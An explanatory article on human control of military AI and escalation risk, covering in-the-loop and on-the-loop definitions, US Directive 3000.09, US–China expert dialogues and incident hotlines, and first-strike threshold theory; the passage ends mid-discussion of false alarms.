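# Human control of military AI and the risk of escalation at machine speed

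## What "human in the loop", decision speed and escalation mean

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, find targets, propose actions and, in some weapons, open fire. Parts of this work have been automatic for decades. Older systems follow rules that engineers wrote, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data, which lets them handle more kinds of information, and faster than any staff of officers could. Governments therefore have to decide which decisions a person must still make. In 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping stated that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is no general answer for the rest of warfare, and officials and scholars discuss the question in terms that are easy to confuse.

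### An aircraft approaches a warship

A warship in disputed waters might detect an unidentified aircraft on radar 150 kilometres away, heading for the ship at 900 kilometres an hour, or 15 kilometres a minute. The step after detection is identification, in which software compares the aircraft's height, speed and radio signals with those of known types and labels it friendly, civilian, hostile or unknown. The next step is a recommendation, such as calling the pilot by radio, sending up a fighter or shooting. The last two steps are approval and firing.

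If the crew believes the aircraft could attack from 30 kilometres away, they have eight minutes while it flies the 120 kilometres to that range. This is their *decision window*, the time between a warning and the last moment when a response would still be useful. If they spend five minutes identifying the aircraft, they have three left for everything else. A missile that skims the waves at 300 metres a second and comes over the horizon 24 kilometres away would give the same crew 80 seconds before it hit.

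With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. A ship's computer may do everything up to recommending a shot, but the missile does not launch until an officer gives the order. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The officer sees a countdown and can press a button to cancel the shot. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes this power as a veto that may have a time limit. With the human *out of the loop*, which Bode calls "off the loop", the computer detects the target and fires with nobody supervising.

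If the officer does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a broken display, the ship holds its fire when the officer is in the loop but shoots when the officer is on the loop.

These labels apply to single actions, so one ship can use several of them at once. A crew may require its own approval for shots at aircraft but let a close-range gun fire at incoming missiles automatically. Weapons that can fire this way have existed for a long time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, pointed out in April 2026 that the Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system on warships and the army's Patriot air defences can, under defined conditions, choose and attack targets without a person triggering each shot. A person does decide to switch on the automatic mode, but may do so hours before a particular aircraft appears on the radar, knowing nothing about it.

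### Weapons that act and software that advises

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further human input. A *decision-support system* is software that gathers information, ranks threats or targets, or recommends actions to a person who decides. Bode divides the uses of these systems into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. On the warship, a descriptive tool would merge the radar and radio data into one picture, a predictive tool would estimate how likely the aircraft is to attack, and a prescriptive tool would put "fire now" or "keep calling the pilot" at the top of a list.

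A single setting can separate the two categories. The software that picked out the aircraft is decision support if the captain must press the button, but it becomes part of an autonomous weapon if it is connected to the launcher. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, therefore argues that the official definition should cover the software that chooses targets and directs the strike, since people still tend to picture the drone or missile when they hear "autonomous weapon". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a serious policy gap.

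A system that only advises cannot fire, but it can still shape the decision. The captain sees the aircraft that the software has flagged and may never look at the ones it has filtered out. The captain also chooses from the options on the screen, and when busy may not think of one that is missing, such as turning the ship away. The software also adds time pressure. When a recommendation arrives within seconds, with a note that the chance of a successful shot is now falling, taking four minutes to think looks like a failure to act. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, describes the same three effects (filtering information, ordering the options and speeding up commitment) and adds that they leave political leaders fewer chances to step in. Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, presents this mainly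 as a way to limit an opponent's choices. The essay offers no measurements and gives less attention to the pressure on the side that owns the software, but the mechanism would work there too.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish two ways existing AI could influence a state's decision to go to war. In automated self-defence, a machine's own response starts the fighting. In decision support, leaders still make the final decision but rely on the machine's predictions about what an adversary will do.

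*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, can weaken that final judgment. If the warship's display labels the aircraft hostile while a radio operator hears what sounds like an airline pilot, an officer with automation bias would believe the display. Bode, citing Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), reports that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress, which are normal in combat. Erskine and Miller expect modern language models to make the problem worse, because fluent text looks carefully reasoned and people are likely to trust it more than a number on a screen.

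### Why armies want to be faster

The usual explanation for the pursuit of speed comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. Boyd described combat as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act (the *OODA loop*). Observing is taking in information, and orienting is interpreting it in light of one's experience, training and expectations. On the warship, detecting the radar contact is observing, concluding that it is a bomber on an attack run is orienting, approving the shot is deciding, and firing is acting.

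The argument for speed is that a side which completes the cycle sooner changes the situation while its enemy is still interpreting the old one. The enemy then decides using outdated information, acts too late, and has to start again. ARI, which wants Congress to limit autonomous weapons, accepts this part of the case for them. It writes that the faster side in a contested engagement holds a structural advantage, and that AI helps most with observing and orienting, where the volume of data overwhelms human analysts. ARI considers it an even stronger argument for autonomy that a drone able to finish its mission alone remains useful after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

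Boyd's cycle is a weaker argument for haste than its popularity suggests. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) shows that the four-step diagram leaves out most of what Boyd thought important. Boyd put orientation at the centre because it "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". A crew that mistakes an airliner for a bomber gains nothing from reaching the next step quickly. Johnson also reports several critics' view that the model fits little besides air combat and has hardly anything to offer on matters such as nuclear brinkmanship. Its defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy, not a tested theory. The model describes how to beat an opponent, but a captain trying to avoid a fight may have good reasons to give the other side more time.

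### How a clash grows

*Escalation* is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant. It can happen in three ways, and the warship can illustrate each.

- **Deliberate escalation** is a step up that its author intends and expects the other side to recognise. The ship's government bombs the airfield from which the aircraft took off, in order to show that it will not tolerate such flights.
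- **Inadvertent escalation** comes from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as a step up. The captain shoots the aircraft down and regards this as ordinary self-defence. The aircraft's government had considered the flight routine, and treats the shot as the first of a war.
- **Accidental escalation** comes from an event that nobody in authority intended. A software fault launches a missile during a drill, and it hits the aircraft.

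The same missile can hit the same aircraft in either inadvertent or accidental escalation, and the other government may be unable to tell which has happened. Automation creates new ways for both to occur. Erskine and Miller mention uncrewed aircraft or submarines that react to each other when they meet, and automatic responses to cyberattacks.

Whether one incident leads to a wider war depends a good deal on *strategic stability*, a situation in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Two countries whose forces could survive a surprise attack can wait and investigate the incident. If each fears that its missiles or command posts would be destroyed in the first hour of an attack, waiting is dangerous, and national leaders may have only minutes to decide.

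### What US policy requires

The main American rule on human control of autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed in November 2012. Its best-known phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise that judgment.

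This wording does not require a person to approve every strike. The directive sets up a review that autonomous weapons must pass before the military may use them, which would make little sense if it banned them. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revised text in January 2023, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A commander who studies the surroundings, decides that only missiles could be approaching, and switches the ship's gun to automatic could plausibly have exercised an appropriate level of judgment. Officials sometimes describe a stricter standard than the text contains. In June 2026 a department official told the news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

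The 2023 revision left the core of the directive unchanged, according to the department's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon may have issued an update, but no revised text had come to light by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the one to use. Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum held more continuity than change.

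In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI Acceleration Strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force and the adoption of AI at "wartime speed". Human Rights Watch, in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), read the strategy as apparently removing the requirement for human judgment. But Directive 3000.09 still contained that requirement in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

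What counts as "appropriate" remains open, as the Arms Control Association also notes. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the phrase into law and specifying some of what it requires. Its draft would require that operators be able to supervise and interrupt a system, and that the system record how it selected targets. The draft would not require human approval for each shot, but it would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

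Other governments favour a different phrase, *meaningful human control*. It has no agreed legal definition, but it usually means control by a person with the time, information and authority to refuse. British defence doctrine uses the term, and *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy in West Point, reports that more than 70 states supported a binding standard along these lines at United Nations talks in March 2026. Under that definition, an officer in the loop who has four seconds and a single coloured symbol to go on might have the power to approve an action but still lack meaningful control over it.

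### Two separate claims

Much of the concern about military AI rests on the claims that faster decisions raise the risk of escalation and that human control limits this risk. These claims are independent and each needs its own evidence, although people who hold one usually hold the other and often present them as a problem and its remedy.

Speed might be dangerous and human control of little help. If the warship's captain has 40 seconds, trusts the display and doesn't see self-defence as provocative, the approval step will not prevent an inadvertent escalation. Alternatively, speed might be harmless, or even useful, while human control still matters. Fast software might recognise an airliner with six minutes to spare, and on another day the officer who has to approve the shot might notice that the software is wrong.

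## What participants in military AI dialogues say, and why

For several years, American and Chinese specialists have met unofficially to discuss military AI. Those who have published their views or spoken to journalists mostly want a person to make any decision that could start or widen a war. They tend to expect both that fast automated systems will make incidents more dangerous and that human control will reduce that danger.

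### Two series of talks

A *Track II dialogue* is a set of unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often former officials, who report back to their governments. (Track I talks are formal talks between governments.) The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. That month, CISS researchers published a set of essays that drew on the talks, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Much of the dialogue's earlier output dealt with vocabulary, including three reports on AI terms.

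Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, while the US and Chinese governments were holding their first official talks on AI in Geneva. The main public account, DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, is based on interviews with American participants, including Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior US official who spoke anonymously. DefenseScoop did not name the organisation that convened the meeting. It was probably not a Brookings–Tsinghua round, because participants said someone had suggested AI as a topic for their series in about 2018, before the Brookings–Tsinghua talks began.

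This second group also spent a long time defining terms. When Shanahan joined in about 2020, its members were writing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan recalled that the two sides understood "lethal autonomous weapons systems" differently and kept misunderstanding each other until both wrote down their definitions. When the Americans said "system", the Chinese term might be translated back as "platform".

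The group then moved to testing, where they disagreed about more than terminology. When they discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. The Americans asked whether a 25 per cent risk of an accident was acceptable, and the official asked in return whether the loss would be one dead American. The former US official who told this story thought it might have been a joke. Even so, both delegations could have signed a sentence calling for "safe" autonomous weapons without noticing how differently they understood the word.

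### How the talks reach governments

Before flying to Thailand, the American team went over its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and it arranged to meet them again after the trip. Much of the reporting back is less formal. One participant, a former senior official, told DefenseScoop that former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues and hope that the Chinese do the same. The official also assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans, but did not mind because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would travel faster.

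It is hard to tell how much influence these talks have. One participant said that without Track II talks, AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the Biden–Xi summit in San Francisco in November 2023, because the subject was complicated and officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. This account is plausible, but it comes from someone who had spent years on the talks, and both governments had plenty of other reasons to raise AI in 2023.

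The two sides also report to different kinds of institution. China's Foreign Ministry assigns AI to its Department of Arms Control, which also handles nuclear weapons, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The United States has no equivalent office, and the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work. A Chinese scholar therefore has an obvious official to send a proposal to, while an American scholar has several, none of whom can speak for the others.

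The participants chose to take part, which limits what their agreement can prove. An officer who thinks talking to China is pointless is unlikely to spend years doing it, and Shanahan acknowledged that many people hold that view. The Chinese government already supports human control of weapons, so Chinese participants' public support for it is weak evidence of what they think in private. The record of these talks is good evidence of the reasons informed people give and the wording both sides can accept, but it doesn't test whether a human decision-maker would stop a crisis from escalating.

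### Green-Land and Blue-Land

The most detailed reason for worry comes from a tabletop exercise that the former senior official described to DefenseScoop. Players talked through a crisis between two countries, which they called Green-Land and Blue-Land to avoid naming the United States and China. In the scenario, an algorithm makes a mistake, and one country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The players for the country that owned the weapon had to prove to the other side that the strike was unintended.

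The participants quickly recognised that between two countries as suspicious of each other as the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side". Each would assume that the killing was intentional. The official thought a government could show otherwise only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency.

A denial would fail because a mistaken shot and a deliberate one leave the same wreckage. The weapon's software, logs and test history could distinguish them, but these all belong to the government under suspicion. Keeping them secret makes that government look guilty, while releasing them reveals how its weapon works, and the other side may still suspect forgery.

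The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw that they would have to go into detail. This is one American's memory of what the Chinese learned, and a Chinese player might describe it differently. The official did not say how many people played or how they argued, so the exercise illustrates a problem but does not provide experimental evidence.

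It also supports human control less directly than it seems to. If a person has to approve every shot, fewer weapons will fire by accident. But if an officer approves a shot because the software has labelled an airliner as a bomber, the government can't say that the algorithm acted alone, and the other side has a better reason to call the killing deliberate.

Neither government would let the other lead an investigation into its weapons, so the group responded by drafting standards for what each country should do on its own after a death or the loss of a major asset, anything from a tank to a ship. The other country would need evidence it could trust that investigators had found the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until its owner had fixed the fault. The Americans hoped to finalise these standards in Thailand.

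Others are more cautious about going into detail. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, wrote in the 2026 collection that on military questions the two countries should build on the principles they already share before starting substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. Sun's reasons are that nuclear and other strategic forces are too sensitive for much openness, and that neither side trusts the other or could easily verify its promises. General principles are easier for leaders to accept, but they would not have helped the players who were trying to explain a pilot's death.

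### Other reasons for wanting a human decision

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, expects governments to have more trouble telling a technical malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. Xiao's concern is not limited to weapons that shoot. Xiao's most developed example is cyber operations, where the evidence is hidden inside computers and there may be no wreckage.

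Experts cited by AsiaOne warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Tracing a cyberattack usually takes far longer, because attackers route their traffic through other people's computers and can copy other people's tools. The government would have to choose a response before it knew what had happened and who was responsible.

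Qi Haotian, who wrote the collection's essay on military AI, sees the danger at the level of a whole theatre of war, where commanders combine intelligence from many sources and direct many units. Qi says a battlefield moving at machine speed "could exceed the control of human commanders or 'seduce' them", and an isolated incident could become a confrontation that nobody can contain. A rule requiring commanders' approval would at least return control to those who had lost it by being too slow. But it would not stop commanders who had been seduced into escalating, perhaps because the software made a quick win look likely, since they would still be in control and could give the approval themselves.

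Another reason is responsibility. Sun counts both who answers for harm and how to keep people in effective control of critical decisions among the problems that the two countries share. The questions are connected because human control makes it easier to establish who is responsible. If an officer approved a strike, that officer can be identified, and there is an order and usually a record. If a weapon chose its own target, the commander who switched it on can blame the engineers, and the engineers can blame the officials who cleared it for use. That will not satisfy a foreign government that wants somebody held to account. But the argument holds only if the approval is real, and an officer with no time to refuse may be blamed for a decision that the software had in practice already made.

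Participants agree most broadly on nuclear weapons, because nobody can undo a nuclear strike. A drone strike on the wrong truck is terrible, but its harm is limited, while a leader who launches nuclear weapons on a false warning may bring about the destruction of their own country. Qi worries that leaders might rely too heavily on recommendations from software that has biased algorithms or flawed data, or that an enemy has manipulated.

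Keeping a person in charge of the launch order would address only part of the risk. Qi points out that AI enters nuclear decisions at many points in a large system of people and machines, not only by "controlling the button". For example, software may filter satellite images before any adviser sees them. Sun, too, regards a complete ban on AI in nuclear command as unrealistic and thinks some uses may be beneficial. Sun suggests breaking nuclear decision-making into steps and looking for the risks in each. This would be slower than declaring a principle, but it would show where human control is weakest.

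### What Sisson and Jiang proposed

In September 2026 two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published recommendations ahead of a summit between Trump and Xi. AsiaOne summarised the recommendations on 17 September.

Sisson's main proposal is that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's strategically important infrastructure or on its *nuclear command, control and communications*, the network of sensors, links and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. Sisson's reasoning is close to that of the role play. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the target country would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

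Jiang proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted protection for critical infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

Jiang addressed a weakness in the other proposals by asking the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could use the same words to justify a different degree of autonomy. With the warship from the previous section, for example, one navy might count a shot as human-controlled only if an officer approved it, while another might require only that an officer had switched on the automatic mode that morning. Both could truthfully report that they kept to the agreement.

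Jiang's last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. In the scenario behind it, one country's AI detects suspicious activity on its own networks and responds automatically. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. With a hotline, the first government could explain that the operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

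Sisson's rule, as AsiaOne reports it, would not clearly cover that scenario, because it applies to starting an attack and the defending country does not think it has started one. For human approval to prevent this kind of inadvertent escalation, a government would have to require it for defensive responses too. Those are the actions network defenders most want to automate, since an intruder can do a lot of damage while an analyst reads the alert.

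Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when AsiaOne reported on them. The same week, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. He cited the use of AI to direct strikes in the US–Israeli war with Iran. In June, Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, had told a United Nations meeting that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation and that weapons should stay under human control. A government can regard AI as decisive in war and also fear its consequences. Qi describes both China and the United States in roughly these terms, as countries that may "win the race but lose security".

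### Will anybody answer the hotline?

The obvious objection to a new hotline is that Chinese officials refused to take American calls on the existing one in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies raised this case in January 2026 and, AsiaOne reports, attributed the refusal to how the Chinese system works. She said junior officers have no authority to improvise with Americans, and nobody wants to speak until the top leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

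If Freeman is right, the problem has little to do with equipment. A software-driven crisis might unfold in minutes, and a hotline that nobody answers until the third day would only help people work out afterwards what went wrong.

As far as is known, neither Jiang nor Sisson has replied directly to Freeman. The closest thing to a reply is the view that officials need practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, takes this view and argues that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before they need to. Routine contact might make a call less alarming to the person who receives it, but it would not give that person any more authority.

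Under Jiang's design, the two governments could agree in advance on a few messages that duty officers could send without asking anyone, such as a notice that an operation is "still under investigation." That notice would not admit anything or commit the sender to anything. Letting officers send such messages would shorten the delay Freeman describes, if Chinese leaders were willing to delegate even this much. Someone would still have to notice the incident in time, so some people prefer circuit breakers, which pause activity automatically.

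### What the two governments have agreed

Official agreement began with the Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons in November 2024, a few months after the Geneva talks. Sun thinks the statement drew a clear red line and could be the basis for further agreement. Sun would like Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too, and would eventually extend it to other strategic weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also considered it an important point of agreement, but noted in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of bringing AI further into their nuclear and related systems. The principle permits this as long as a person makes the final decision.

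The United States and China have found wider agreements harder. In February 2026 neither country signed the declaration of the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series of international conferences on voluntary principles for military AI. They may still accept the principles. As Qi notes, the United States already has its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. China has long argued for writing the rules at the United Nations, and has published a position paper on military AI. But the two countries, the largest military powers in AI, have yet to accept the same detailed text.

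In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to open government talks on AI. During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, the two sides announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their descriptions together, and the wording is almost the same. The White House called the channel "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese text has "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines an incident or mentions the armed forces, so the channel may be quite different from Jiang's military hotline. The announcement's resemblance to the experts' recommendations is also weak evidence that the experts influenced their governments, because the recommendations appeared only about two weeks earlier, when official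 talks on AI were already planned.

Xi called for keeping AI "under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, but Trump resisted restrictions. He was reluctant to add guardrails because the United States might lose its lead as a result, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

At the summit, the two sides also promised that their militaries would sign a memorandum on communication in ordinary military crises "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). This memorandum is more relevant to Freeman's objection than the AI channel is, but it has moved slowly. Officers from both sides discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Neither the American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis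 Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), nor the Chinese defence ministry's statement, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions AI or a signed memorandum. In mid-November, disagreements within the US administration were holding up the negotiations, according to Tserkovny's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a Russian news item that cites the South China Morning Post.

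Later that month the two militaries met in Shanghai to review their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. These rules would apply to an incident like the one with the warship, or to the death of Blue-Land's pilot. The Chinese summary, China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), does not mention AI or uncrewed vehicles. Officials may have discussed them anyway, but at least in public, different people are discussing AI and collisions at sea in separate talks.

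The broadest commitment so far came from a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he then described something narrower, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No joint text or Chinese confirmation had come to light by early December, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

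If Bessent's account is accurate, this goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it leaves open most of what Jiang wanted the two countries to define. A person could be "involved" by approving an attack, watching it, or having switched on the system the day before. The word "major" matters even more, because a ship's gun firing automatically at an approaching aircraft is not a major operation, so the narrower version would probably allow it. The crisis between Green-Land and Blue-Land began with a single shot of that kind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

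## How faster and better information can raise uncertainty and escalation: the theory

Many participants in the US–Chinese talks expect faster military AI to make crises more dangerous. Theorists have described several ways in which more information can leave leaders less certain about a crisis, or more inclined to attack. These effects aren't obvious, because armies buy sensors and software to know more, and ignorance of a rival's strength or plans has helped to start many wars. Nearly all the work on them consists of arguments and models. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that militaries have only begun to bring AI into nuclear systems, so nobody can yet measure its effect.

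### Facts, meaning and reactions

A government in a crisis can be uncertain about the facts (which ships, aircraft and missiles are where), their meaning (why they are there) and the rival's reaction (what it will do next, including in response to the government's own moves). Sensors and software mainly help with the facts. With a better radar, a warship's captain would learn sooner that an approaching aircraft is a bomber. But the bomber would look the same on the screen whether it was about to attack, testing the ship's defences or flying its usual patrol. The radar also can't show how the bomber's government will respond if the ship sends up a fighter.

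*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, gives the example of China's large exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Taiwan reported the aircraft and ships, so the basic facts were public, but governments in the region still had to work out whether the exercise was a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war.

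Better information can make the other two uncertainties worse. An air-defence staff that used to notice ten unusual movements a month might notice 500 once software sorts the data. Even if all 500 reports are accurate, each needs an explanation. If the staff send aircraft to investigate, the rival has to interpret those flights and may respond, and the staff then have to explain that response too.

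### How accurate data can make a crisis harder to read

Reports can arrive faster than anyone can reconcile them. Sergeant First Class Jerae Perez, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a platoon leader whose drone video shows an empty tree line while the digital map from headquarters marks the same trees as a likely enemy position. Both sources show high confidence. Perez expects the platoon leader to hesitate and worries that the enemy will take the initiative. Perez gives no measurements, and in a crisis between nuclear powers some hesitation might be welcome. But a commander who must decide before the reports agree has to pick one, and may well pick the most frightening.

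Sensors also record movement much better than intent. Engineers can train software on thousands of pictures of missile launchers leaving their garages, but the pictures may not show whether the launchers are going to an exercise, hiding because their owner fears an attack, or preparing to fire. The problem is worse for nuclear warning. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, since there is no large collection of real ones.

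Precautions can then turn a mistaken reading into a real problem. The RSIS commentary argues that leaders need less confidence to respond to an event than to explain it, because a limited precaution seems safer than doing nothing. Suppose Country B delivers extra fuel to an airbase for an exercise, and Country A's software flags the deliveries as unusual. Within ten minutes, A moves its own aircraft to scattered airfields, where they would be harder to destroy. B's software detects this almost at once, and B sends its missile launchers into the forest. A's analysts see the launchers moving, which seems to confirm that the fuel was for an attack, although B moved them in response to A's precaution. Both governments have acted sensibly, but each has unintentionally alarmed the other. With slower sensors, A might have learned of the fuel a day later, along with the news of the exercise.

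Good information can also create a deadline. A commander who doesn't know where an enemy launcher is loses little by waiting until tomorrow. Once a drone has found the launcher, the commander may have 20 minutes before it drives away. Waiting means losing a target that took great effort to find, and a government that tracks dozens of launchers at once may never again know where so many of them are. Leaders therefore have more to lose by postponing the decision, even though the data don't show whether an attack is wise.

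Neither side knows what the other's AI can detect. A government that relies on hidden submarines might remain calm in a crisis if it believes they are safe. If it suspects that its rival's software can find them, it has to plan for the worst, even if the suspicion is wrong. The rival can't easily settle the matter, because explaining how well the software works would help the submarines evade it, and a denial would convince nobody. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* presents a formal version of this problem. In its models, two states begin with no secrets and then invest in their armed forces before they bargain. Each gains by keeping the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

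Software can also misclassify attempts to calm a crisis. A navy might withdraw its ships by 50 kilometres to show restraint, and the other side's system might classify the move as clearing the area before a missile attack. The navy cannot check this in advance because it has never seen the system.

Finally, deception is more useful against an opponent that depends on data. *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025) explains that "fog-of-war machines", a term used by the RAND Corporation analyst Edward Geist, combine AI-generated fakes with false radio signals and radar deception. Such systems could hide an attack or simulate one. They also make honest reassurance less convincing, because a government that knows its rival can fake a picture of bombers returning to base has reason to doubt a real one.

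### When striking first looks sensible

Some of these mechanisms change what leaders believe, while others change how sure they need to be before they attack. The simple calculation below uses illustrative numbers to separate the two effects.

Suppose that Country A is deciding whether to strike Country B. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B is about to attack. Let *c* be the cost to A of striking when B was not going to attack, which means starting a needless war. Let *g* be the loss that A avoids by striking first when B really was about to attack. Striking first then looks better than waiting if

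*p* · *g* > (1 − *p*) · *c*

The two sides are equal when *p* = *c* / (*c* + *g*), which is A's threshold for attacking. If *c* is 90 and *g* is 10, the threshold is 90/100, or 0.90, so A would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming. Now suppose that B's software learns to track A's mobile missiles. B could then destroy most of them in a surprise attack, which makes waiting much more dangerous for A and raises *g* to 90. The threshold falls to 90/180, or 0.50, even if B bought the software purely for defence. A would now strike if it thought an attack slightly more likely than not.

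A's own tracking would lower the threshold too. If A can find B's missiles, a first strike leaves B with fewer to fire back, whether or not B had planned to attack. That raises *g* and lowers *c*. If *c* again starts at 90 and *g* at 10, a shift of 40 in each would make both 50 and lower the threshold to 0.50.

The idea comes from *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), which Daniel Ellsberg wrote as an economist at RAND. He called the threshold the "critical risk" and warned that when it is low, a nuclear strike could be a rational response to the very ambiguous signs of attack that every warning system produces from time to time. One of his examples was a plan to place American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would add little to deterrence, because the Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack. But they would be dangerous if the United States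 fired first, so each side would gain more from striking first and both thresholds would fall. Software that can find an enemy's missiles but can't protect one's own would have a similar effect.

Each side's fear can then increase the other's. If A knows that B's threshold has dropped, A has more reason to expect an attack, and B can work this out. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether two rational players could multiply a small initial danger in this way. Ellsberg thought the interaction mattered most when both thresholds were low.

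Ellsberg's remedy was to make nuclear forces hard to destroy, for example by putting them on submarines. If A could retaliate just as well after being hit, it would gain almost nothing by going first, so *g* would be close to zero and the threshold close to 1. Leaders could then wait "when the lights start flashing", as Schelling put it in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to AI and expects governments that trust their ability to strike back to take fewer risks with AI. A government that fears losing its missiles in the first hour has more reason to automate its response.

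### Why most alarms are false

The threshold matters only if A's belief that an attack is coming can reach it, and a single alarm may be weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless observations, and that one observation in a million is of a real attack. In a million observations, the system will probably catch the one attack and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in 1,000 is real, although an officer who has heard that the system is "99 per cent accurate" might assume that nearly all of them are.

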